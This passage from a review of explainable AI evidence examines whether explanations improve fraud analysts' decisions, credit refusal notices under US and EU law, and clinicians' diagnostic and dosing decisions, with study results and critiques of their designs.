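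No version reliably improved accuracy. The best one multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.19, but the margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by around 50%. This agrees with the earlier finding that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. The evidence about fraud analysts is weak, though, because only five participants did that job professionally and the results combine all five tasks. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also went back to measuring plain accuracy and did not include a placebo. Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, employed researchers on all three studies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

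OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has reported much better results, but from a weaker study design. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's system for detecting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A language model turns the ten largest SHAP scores for each suspicious customer into a written explanation. In the first month, three analysts confirmed 89% of 302 alerts, compared with 61% of 211 alerts a month under the old system of fixed rules.

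The bank introduced the new detection model and the explanations together, so the improvement could have come entirely from better detection. The analysts who decided whether an alert was correct also read the explanations, and a persuasive one could have led them to confirm an alert about an innocent customer. The analysts said the explanations reduced the mental effort of reviewing alerts, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the analysts' decisions on similar alerts with and without explanations.

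Other recent work also did not test how explanations affect decisions. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that traced the path of suspicious funds than to lists of features. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a language model that investigates simulated payments and writes up its reasons. The researchers ran no study with fraud analysts and warn companies not to treat a written rationale as evidence of a good decision. They recommend first checking whether the language model's verdicts are better than applying a cut-off to the original fraud score.

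## Are the reasons given for credit decisions accurate and useful?

A fraud analyst who distrusts an explanation can look at the rest of the data, but a refused borrower usually can't, because the lender doesn't share its model or the other applications. US lenders have to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, but those reasons can be inaccurate about what the model did or useless to the applicant.

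### What US law requires

A US lender must give a customer an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, worsens the terms of an account or turns down a request for a higher limit. The notice must either state the principal reasons for the decision or tell the customer about the right to ask for them. This duty comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B.

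The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues interpret this as a legal requirement of faithfulness. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Blattner and Spiess add in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) that lenders need not state whether the applicant's value was too high or too low, and that the rules discourage listing more than four reasons.

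Congress thought lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to give applicants notices explaining why they were refused. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to correct errors in their records. Deterring discrimination mainly requires accurate reasons, but applicants also need reasons they can understand and act on.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, confirmed in circulars that the duty to give reasons applies to decisions made by complex algorithms. Its 2022 circular reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of any post-hoc explanation method they used for notices, but did not specify how. The bureau also told lenders not to use standard checklists to misrepresent their reasons, according to The Financial Brand's *Banks*, a trade-press article. The CFPB withdrew the circulars in 2025 along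 with other guidance.

A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 has changed other parts of Regulation B. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, the rule covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. Disparate impact is harm that a practice causes to a protected group, whether or not discrimination was intended. As Shanklin and colleagues note, the rule left in place the duty to send notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on how this duty applies to complex models.

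### One bank's procedure

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to calculate the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the refused applicant with an approved reference, a real or invented applicant whom the model would accept:

1. Choose the approved reference.
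2. Combine closely related inputs into factors, such as several measures of overdue debt.
3. Subtract the reference's risk score from the applicant's.
4. Divide the difference among the factors using Shapley's method, with the reference's value standing in for any factor not yet introduced.
5. Give the factors with the largest contributions as the reasons.

The risk score here is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default. Ordinary SHAP compares an applicant with an average over many others. This version compares two profiles, which suits a notice that has to explain why the lender refused one application when it would have approved another.

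Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated credit card applications, using a model that refused anyone whose chance of default was above 25%. For two refusals, the table shows how much each factor contributed to the difference from the approved reference.

| Factor | Applicant with a 29% chance of default | Applicant with an 86% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
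| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Overdue accounts | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Share of credit in use | 0.5% | −0.3% |

A credit inquiry is a lender's request to see someone's credit record, usually because that person has applied for credit.

Combining inputs changed the reasons for the riskier applicant. When each input had its own score, the two highest-scoring were the number of accounts overdue by 30 days and the total amount overdue. A notice limited to two reasons would have described the same problem twice and left out the applicant's short credit history.

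The approved reference in this example had only a 1.6% chance of default. The rejected applicant had a 29% chance and missed the cut-off by 0.22 in log-odds, but the procedure explained the full gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. It therefore mostly explained how the applicant differed from a very safe customer. The applicant's three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01 to that gap. Since the model's response to inquiries was close to a straight line, one fewer would probably have been enough for approval. But the leading reason given was the length of the applicant's credit history, which the applicant could increase only by waiting.

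Nair and colleagues discuss other references, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant and the nearest point the applicant could reach by changing only certain inputs. They warn that the position of the cut-off is an estimate, and that a lender may struggle to explain to customers why it compared each of them with someone different. They don't calculate the reasons these references would produce.

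### A different comparison, a different reason

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of reference matters. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) They simulated credit records, trained a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 approved applicants whose risk was just below the cut-off, chosen either at random or because the model's trees grouped them most often with the refused applicant.

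Switching from random to similar applicants changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Errors in the model mattered much less. When the researchers replaced the model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults, keeping the same approved applicants, the leading reason changed for about 7% of refusals.

One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. Positive scores count towards refusal.

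| Factor | Compared with random approved applicants | Compared with similar approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Card and other revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group were also using 53% of their credit on average, but only 54% of them had any late payments, so late payments account for the gap. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but they were using only 27% of their credit, so revolving credit becomes the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was especially large.

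Regulation B leaves the choice of comparison open. Its official interpretation gives two examples, comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants, and allows other methods. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off and in the direction of the refused applicant, because the notice should show where the application fell short of qualifying. That supports using similar applicants, but this comparison plays down any problem the applicant shares with them. It would rank this applicant's seriously overdue account second to card borrowing. A notice with two reasons would include both, whereas the random comparison would omit card borrowing.

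The random comparison also makes the age of the credit file the second reason, although this applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. The score is close to what the true formula gives, because the researchers built a simulation in which a long credit history is riskier for people who are using much of their credit. But almost anyone who read "length of credit history" on a notice would assume that theirs was too short, so the reason would mislead the applicant even though it is faithful to the model.

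Sudjianto and Burakov also calculate how much a factor changes the chance of default once the rest of the record is known. This quantity doesn't depend on a choice of approved applicants. Suppose 10% of people with the same other details default, and an applicant's card borrowing raises the estimate to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the quantity is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. For the applicant in the table, it is 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for revolving credit. The researchers say this quantity is not a reason to give in a notice, because it measures information about default, whereas a notice has to explain the lender's score.

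A lender that chooses the comparison after seeing the results can influence which reasons it gives. Choosing the method beforehand and recording why would be safer, especially if the notices are meant to deter discrimination.

### Factors that matter only together

Even with a fixed reference, Shapley scores may not identify the changes that would help an applicant most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

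| Factor | Shapley score | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley's method splits the joint effect of payment history and utilisation equally between them, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries and omit utilisation. But correcting either the history or the utilisation would remove the whole joint effect of 4. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check it.

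Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. In the earlier loan model, missing both kinds of payment counted no more than missing one. If an applicant had missed both, correcting either one alone would change nothing, so neither would count as a reason.

The example depends partly on the length of the notice, since a notice with four reasons would list every factor. The problem still occurs when a model has more factors than the notice can list. A lender could also treat the interacting pair as a single factor, which would then rank first with a score of 4. However, Nair and colleagues combine inputs that are closely correlated, and interacting inputs may not be.

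### Testing the tools that lenders can buy

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, worked with the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab to test tools from seven companies, along with open-source tools such as LIME and SHAP. They used credit records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of US consumers. Every company had to explain the same four models, which ranged from a logistic regression, the traditional kind of credit model, to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four companies also supplied their own models.

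The researchers judged the explanations of refusals by three criteria:

- **Fidelity** is their term for faithfulness. They checked whether other applicants who resembled the refused person on the named inputs were also likely to be refused. They also checked whether improving those inputs lowered the predicted risk more than improving randomly chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the named ones.
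- **Consistency** is whether different tools name the same inputs for the same applicant.
- **Usability** is whether the named inputs offer the applicant a feasible way to be approved within a year.

Some tools had high fidelity for both simple and complex models, while others did no better than picking inputs at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so a lender's choice of tool matters more when its model has hundreds of inputs.

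Tools with high fidelity mostly agreed, particularly when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another might list payments 60 days late, and both would count as mortgage delinquency. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that the tools are right. Many of the companies build on the same open-source methods, so their tools could make the same mistakes.

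The usability results were worse. Even with the best tools, changing only a few of the named inputs was unlikely to turn a refusal into an approval. Changing broader groups of related inputs could plausibly do so. This seems closer to what happens when someone pays off a credit card, which changes their balance, their utilisation and any other input calculated from them. The calculation involved no applicants, so it shows what the model would do if the inputs changed, but not whether people would manage to change them.

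Like the earlier benchmarks, these tests are more useful for rejecting tools than for certifying them. The researchers had no ground truth, so they could only compare the tools with each other and with these baselines. The published results also don't name the companies, so a lender would have to repeat the tests on its own model.

The tests also did not check the reasons that applicants receive. Lenders have to translate a model's inputs into phrases that people understand, and many use the standard ones in Regulation B, such as "Length of employment". The researchers could not test this translation because the credit bureau that supplied the data required them to hide what some inputs meant. A lender could identify the right inputs and still describe them badly. Lenders may also refuse people under rules outside the model, for example because of a past bankruptcy, and an explanation of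 the model's score would not include that reason.

### Explanations that borrowers can use

European law puts more emphasis on whether the person can understand the explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract (C-203/22). It held that data protection law entitles such people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient. In the interaction example, such an explanation could be that lower utilisation would cut the applicant's risk score by 4.

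Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Credit scoring counts as high-risk. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right was to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, so that date may no longer hold.

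The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no rule specifically on explaining AI, but it requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers. In *Credit where credit is due*, researchers from the FCA and the University of Warwick ran a test of this kind (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them to imagine that they had applied for a credit card. Each participant saw five applications in random order, with the applicant's details and the lender's decision, chose whether to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

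The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation:

- **All data** listed everything available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants, but not which items the algorithm had used.
- **Inputs used** listed only the items that the algorithm had considered, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt the application.
- **Combined** added the sources and averages to the list of inputs used.
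- **Combined with rule** also gave the exact decision rule.

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the letters that participants read. For an application that the algorithm correctly accepted, the letter showing all the data had six rows, including income and credit limit. The letter showing only the inputs the algorithm used had two rows, for debt collection accounts and late payments. The rule, slightly shortened, was to accept an application if both numbers were below 0.5.

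Two of the five decisions were correct. In one of the three wrong refusals, the algorithm used a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it did not consider relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

The table gives results for the all-data group, and the difference from that group in percentage points for the others.

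| | All data | Inputs used | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal relying on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal ignoring relevant inputs | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident about challenging decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
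| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

Every difference of two points or more in the table is statistically significant. Participants who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt more confident about challenging its decisions but were worse at judging them on average. They were better at identifying the algorithm's most important input, which was tested in a separate question. In the all-data group, 67% answered it correctly, and the other groups scored 16 to 18 points higher. An evaluation based on confidence or on that question would have favoured the explanations that made people worse at spotting faulty logic.

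Before the experiment, the researchers chose five percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. By that standard, only the version with the rule was meaningfully worse overall. The effects on the two errors of logic were all larger than five points, but the benefit for wrong data was not. The size of the overall effect depends on the mix of cases, and two of the researchers' five cases contained errors of logic. If most real mistakes came from wrong data, a list of the inputs used might be slightly better than a list of all the data.

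### Why might more detail have made judgements worse?

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that a wrong entry is easier to spot in a short list, which would explain why people found the false debt collection account slightly more often when they saw only the inputs used. The second is that information about the algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule, not whether the rule was sensible.

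The best evidence for the second hypothesis comes from comparing the combined explanation with and without the rule, because nothing else differed. Adding the rule reduced correct judgements by 12 points when the algorithm relied on one input, by 5 points when it ignored relevant inputs, and by 2 points for the wrong data.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret because the explanations differed in more than one way. Everyone could see the applicant's income in the profile, but the all-data letter repeated it next to the average of about £43,000. Letters that covered only the inputs the algorithm used left out income when the algorithm had ignored it. Participants who read letters without it may have done worse partly because nothing drew their attention to an income of £280,000.

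The letters also warned that the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a "valid, appropriate reason". An applicant who saw that the lender had followed its rule might reasonably have concluded that they had no such reason.

Whether the last two refusals were wrong is also debatable. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if they predicted that the applicant would not miss a payment, and they acknowledge that real lenders set their own criteria. A participant who thought that a lender could reasonably turn down a rich applicant with a debt collection account would have lost marks for accepting the refusal. Participants could check the error directly only in the wrong-data case.

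The experiment had no group without an explanation, because the researchers thought little could be learned from asking people to judge decisions without knowing how the lender had made them. It could therefore compare kinds of explanation but couldn't show whether any of them was better than none. It also didn't include a placebo explanation.

Participants judged invented applications with the correct details in front of them, but a real borrower who is refused credit may have to obtain a credit report or remember an old debt. Real borrowers also have more to gain from a challenge, so they might read the explanation more carefully or dispute every refusal regardless of the explanation. A lender could test how real borrowers respond by randomly varying the notices it sends, within the law, and recording how many people correct an error or obtain credit within a year.

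## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Clinicians can check an explanation more easily than rejected loan applicants can, because they have the scan or the patient's records in front of them. A radiologist who sees a heat map centred on the patient's shoulder may reject the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia. The Prescience experiment with anaesthetists could not show whether explanations help in this way, because nobody saw the risk estimate without its explanation. Several later experiments compared clinicians' decisions with and without explanations of the AI's output.

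### What explanations add to the AI's output

In each of the four experiments below, the same clinicians judged the same cases with the AI's output alone and then with an explanation as well.

| Task | Clinicians | Explanation | No AI | AI output | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading brain tumours | 35 | Heat map | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Telling melanomas from moles | 76 | Named feature, outlined on the image | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
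| Dating pregnancies | 10 | Similar parts of earlier scans | Error of 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Setting insulin doses | 8 | Ten most important factors | Error of 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

Clinicians did slightly better with explanations in all four, but the gain was statistically significant only for melanoma.

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) ran the brain tumour experiment, in which each neurosurgeon read 25 MRI scans. According to Ud Din and colleagues, who reviewed it, the heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many slightly noisy copies of an image. With the AI's output, each surgeon read about 1.3 more scans correctly. Adding the heat map raised this by another 0.2, or one more scan for every five surgeons. When surgeons changed their decisions because of the heat map, 31% of the changes were wrong.

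*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations based on the visual criteria that dermatologists already use. The software named the feature it was most confident about and outlined it on a magnified photograph of the skin. Each dermatologist judged 16 photographs, half of them melanomas. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations, which is roughly one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

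The dermatologists first saw the photographs with the AI's output alone, then saw them again with explanations at least two weeks later. No comparison group judged the photographs twice with the output alone, so some of the gain may be due to practice. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember individual medical images poorly, but the dermatologists could still have become more used to the task. Among the 25 who took part on site, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

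Participants' results in the pregnancy experiment differed widely, which the average doesn't show. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. Sonographers normally measure the head, so none of them had training in judging age by eye. The AI marked parts of each image and showed similar-looking parts of scans from its training data.

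Six participants were more accurate with the explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four were less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four lost interest in the algorithm after seeing its explanations and stopped looking at its predictions. Nicolson and colleagues found no prior characteristic, such as experience or attitude to AI, that predicted who would benefit, though ten participants are too few to rule one out.

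The study's statistical test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a real effect harder to detect. A paired test on the ten published changes also found no statistically significant improvement. The average improvement was 1.4 days, with a margin of error from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done much better by copying its estimates than they did with its explanations.

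The insulin experiment in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far doctors' doses were from those chosen by three specialists. Neither the AI's output nor the explanation changed that distance significantly by itself, but the two together did. The doctors' confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5.

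### Explanations designed to agree with doctors

He and colleagues started with a version of Shapley's method that scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones. Specialists then reviewed the explanations, and the researchers turned their objections into rules. The software chooses scores that make this total as small as possible:

total = misfit with the model's outputs + Σ λₖ × (violation of medical rule *k*)

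The misfit keeps the explanation close to what the model did, while the second part moves it towards what doctors believe. The larger λₖ is, the further the explanation can depart from what the model did in order to satisfy rule *k*.

In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch then rose. The original explanation listed this as a reason to give less insulin, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added the rule, the explanation listed it as a reason to give more. The share of explanation items that specialists considered fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3% after the researchers added all the rules.

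This makes the explanations more plausible but possibly less faithful. If the dosing model really did lower the dose in response to rising blood sugar, the original explanation exposed a dangerous fault that the new one would hide.

The melanoma software has a milder version of this problem. One part of its final layer predicts the diagnosis and another predicts the visual features, so the software could correctly name a feature on the skin that had little influence on its diagnosis. The dermatologist may still find it useful to have the feature pointed out.

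He and colleagues also tested bad explanations on ten cases, made by shuffling the factors and their scores. Specialists removed any combination that might make medical sense. The system's benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors, which suggests the doctors did read the explanations. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the fall may only reflect doctors' lower confidence when the explanations made no sense.

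### Do explanations protect clinicians from a wrong AI?

The best-known test of this is a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the AI's output.

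| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased AI, and that difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from 3 points worse to 7 points better, so heat maps like these could have a modest benefit but are very unlikely to cancel out most of the harm from a biased model.

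The closest later studies used other tasks and far fewer clinicians, so they are not direct replications, but most are no more encouraging. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 2024) recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked when they received safe and unsafe advice. The physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Chanda and colleagues found that dermatologists examined a case more closely when they disagreed with the AI, with or without explanations. This closer examination gives little protection against persuasive mistakes, because doctors who accept a wrong answer have no disagreement to prompt it.

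Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten clinicians an AI's predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, with three kinds of explanation for each patient. Each clinician saw five correct predictions followed by five wrong ones. On average, they agreed with 8.6 of the ten predictions (86%), so even if they accepted all five correct ones, they also accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong ones (72%).

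The study had no group without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused this result. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. Still, three explanations per patient were evidently not enough to make these clinicians reject most of the wrong predictions.

More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer diagnoses, adding the AI's confidence and then maps of the tumour's location. Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the AI's output alone, and found the explanations harder to understand. In *Evaluating the Explainability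 of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, a small study by Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), six radiologists became more confident in the AI's predictions when they saw explanations, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

Only six of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed were designed to test whether explanations make users less likely to accept wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit came from a group led by Federico Cabitza and changed how doctors worked with the AI. One showed doctors similar past cases, and the other presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. They had 16 and ten participants, so this approach needs a larger test, but it seems more promising than adding a heat map to an answer the doctor has already seen.

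### Over-reliance when the answer is a number

A fetal age or an insulin dose is rarely exactly right, so researchers cannot simply count how often clinicians accept wrong answers. Nicolson and colleagues used a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the AI estimates 24 and the sonographer settles on 23, the weight given to the AI is (20 − 23)/(20 − 24) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it. The average weight was 0.65 with the AI's output and 0.71 with explanations, but the change was not significant.

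They counted moving towards the AI's estimate as appropriate reliance if that estimate was closer to the truth than the sonographer's first one, and as over-reliance if it was further away. With explanations, appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of estimates, but this increase was also not significant.

With this definition, researchers don't have to decide how close an estimate must be to count as right, but it can penalise good judgement. Suppose the true age is 21 weeks, the sonographer first says 20, the AI says 24 and the sonographer settles on 21. The final estimate is exactly right, but it counts as over-reliance because the AI's estimate was worse than the sonographer's first one. Studies that use this measure therefore also need to report the error in the final estimates.

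### Content, task or study design?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or medical concepts look more promising than heat maps. This is plausible because a dermatologist can check whether a named feature is present, whereas a heat map only marks an area of the image.

The evidence that explanations improve clinicians' decisions is weaker than it first appears. For explanations based on examples, Ud Din and colleagues rely most on an experiment with 118 people that compared counterfactual images with heat maps. The participants were not medical experts, so the experiment cannot show what helps a clinician. For explanations based on concepts, they compare studies of prostate scans. Ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly and seven others responded well to interactive explanations based on concepts, but the studies differed in much more than the explanations.

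Comparing the melanoma and brain tumour experiments also does not show whether one kind of explanation is more helpful than the other. Only the dermatologists' gain was statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 5 percentage points, which includes the neurosurgeons' gain of 0.8.

An earlier study by Chanda and colleagues used the same kind of expert criteria and found no significant improvement over the AI's output. They suggest this may be because the earlier software was less accurate and showed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones, and because the dermatologists also had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. If these details caused the result, using medical criteria is not enough by itself.

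A preference for an explanation's format can also be mistaken for a preference for its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a version of occlusion, a simpler method. Members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted occlusion more. After the researchers accounted for format, occlusion kept its advantage only when it was written as text and SHAP was drawn as a chart. A study that compares a SHAP chart with a written clinical explanation may therefore be measuring a preference for text over charts.

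The task limits what an explanation can add. A dermatologist can look for the named feature in the photograph, and a doctor setting an insulin dose can look up yesterday's blood sugar. By contrast, the sonographers had no established way to judge whether two patches of skull looked the same age. One sonographer found the explanations "very confusing" because the marked areas often seemed unrelated to the image.

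Study design probably accounts for the largest reported gains. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without help and then again with heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, and the heat maps showed where the AI had found something suspicious. A second reading with only the AI's output might have produced the same improvement.

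The four experiments at the start of this section do separate the effect of the AI's output from that of the explanation, and they found much smaller gains. All four still showed the explanation last, so practice could explain some of the remaining gain. To find out whether an explanation's content matters, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to see heat maps, medical criteria or the output alone, using the same cases and the same AI.

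### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians' preferences depend on whom researchers ask and what they show them. Participants in Bergomi and colleagues' study preferred SHAP to a decision tree and a diagram of probabilities, choosing it in 58% of cases. However, when two clinicians with similar experience but different specialties rated the same explanations, their agreement never reached the level usually called moderate.

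In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular staff also liked SHAP charts, mainly for the colours and the quick overview. Several needed help with the labels, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Staff wanted the charts to show the normal range for each measurement. Many approved of the explanations because they matched their own clinical experience. That match makes the explanations plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the model.

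*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) recorded clinicians' decisions as well as their opinions. It gave 63 surgeons and physicians advice about ordering blood products before surgery. They were more likely to accept the advice with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP explanation or the result alone. Clinicians who trusted the system more, or were more satisfied with it, also accepted its advice more often.

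Higher acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right, so this result does not show that clinical explanations lead to better decisions.

Nicolson and colleagues found that the sonographers who said the explanations had helped them were generally the ones whose estimates had improved, which suggests that such opinions can be informative. But the sonographers gave these opinions after finishing the task, so a hospital could not have used them to choose who should see explanations. By contrast, the 27 ophthalmologists in a study that Ud Din and colleagues describe often thought they understood explanations better than they did.

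### When explanations conflict

It is unclear how much it matters to clinicians if two explanation methods disagree about the same alert. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians alerts that a patient was likely to deteriorate, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm as the main factor, while the other left it out. For another patient, both methods included the vital sign that had set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

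The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and some pointed out that doctors often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A few worried that ambiguous factors would cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that information without context would be "sufficient to make me less certain".

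This attitude seems reasonable for an alert whose main purpose is to send someone to the bedside. It would be less reasonable if the explanation decided the treatment, because a doctor might respond differently to falling blood pressure than to a high temperature. Every alert in the interviews was correct, so the clinicians never faced a false alarm, where a disagreement between explanations might have been a useful warning. Interviews like these can only show what clinicians expect to do, which may differ from what they would do during a busy shift.

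### The evidence as a whole

Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 evaluations with clinicians and other users and found that more than 80% tested post-hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence, but they often took more mental effort and did not match how clinicians reason.

Ud Din and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical imaging. Of the 51 studies they reviewed, 37 used heat maps or other feature attributions, and the median study had ten clinicians. The table shows results from the studies that measured each outcome directly.

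| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 91% |
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust | 33 | 73% |
| Quality of decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Protection against wrong outputs | 6 | 33% |

The 68% figure for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues count the brain tumour experiment as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but almost all of that gain came from the AI's output. Elsewhere in the review, they cite the experiment as evidence that heat maps add nothing significant. The 68% may include other studies whose gains came mostly from the AI's output.

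The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and not all of these tested how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. One surveyed the opinions of 97 clinicians, and another is the experiment with people who were not medical experts. Judging by the review's descriptions, only the brain tumour and breast cancer studies compared clinicians' decisions with and without an explanation of the same AI's output. Neither found that explanations improved accuracy.

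The review also omits the melanoma experiment, possibly because the search required a term such as "survey" or "questionnaire". The experiment had more clinicians than most of the studies in the review, and including it would make the overall evidence slightly more favourable to explanations based on medical criteria.

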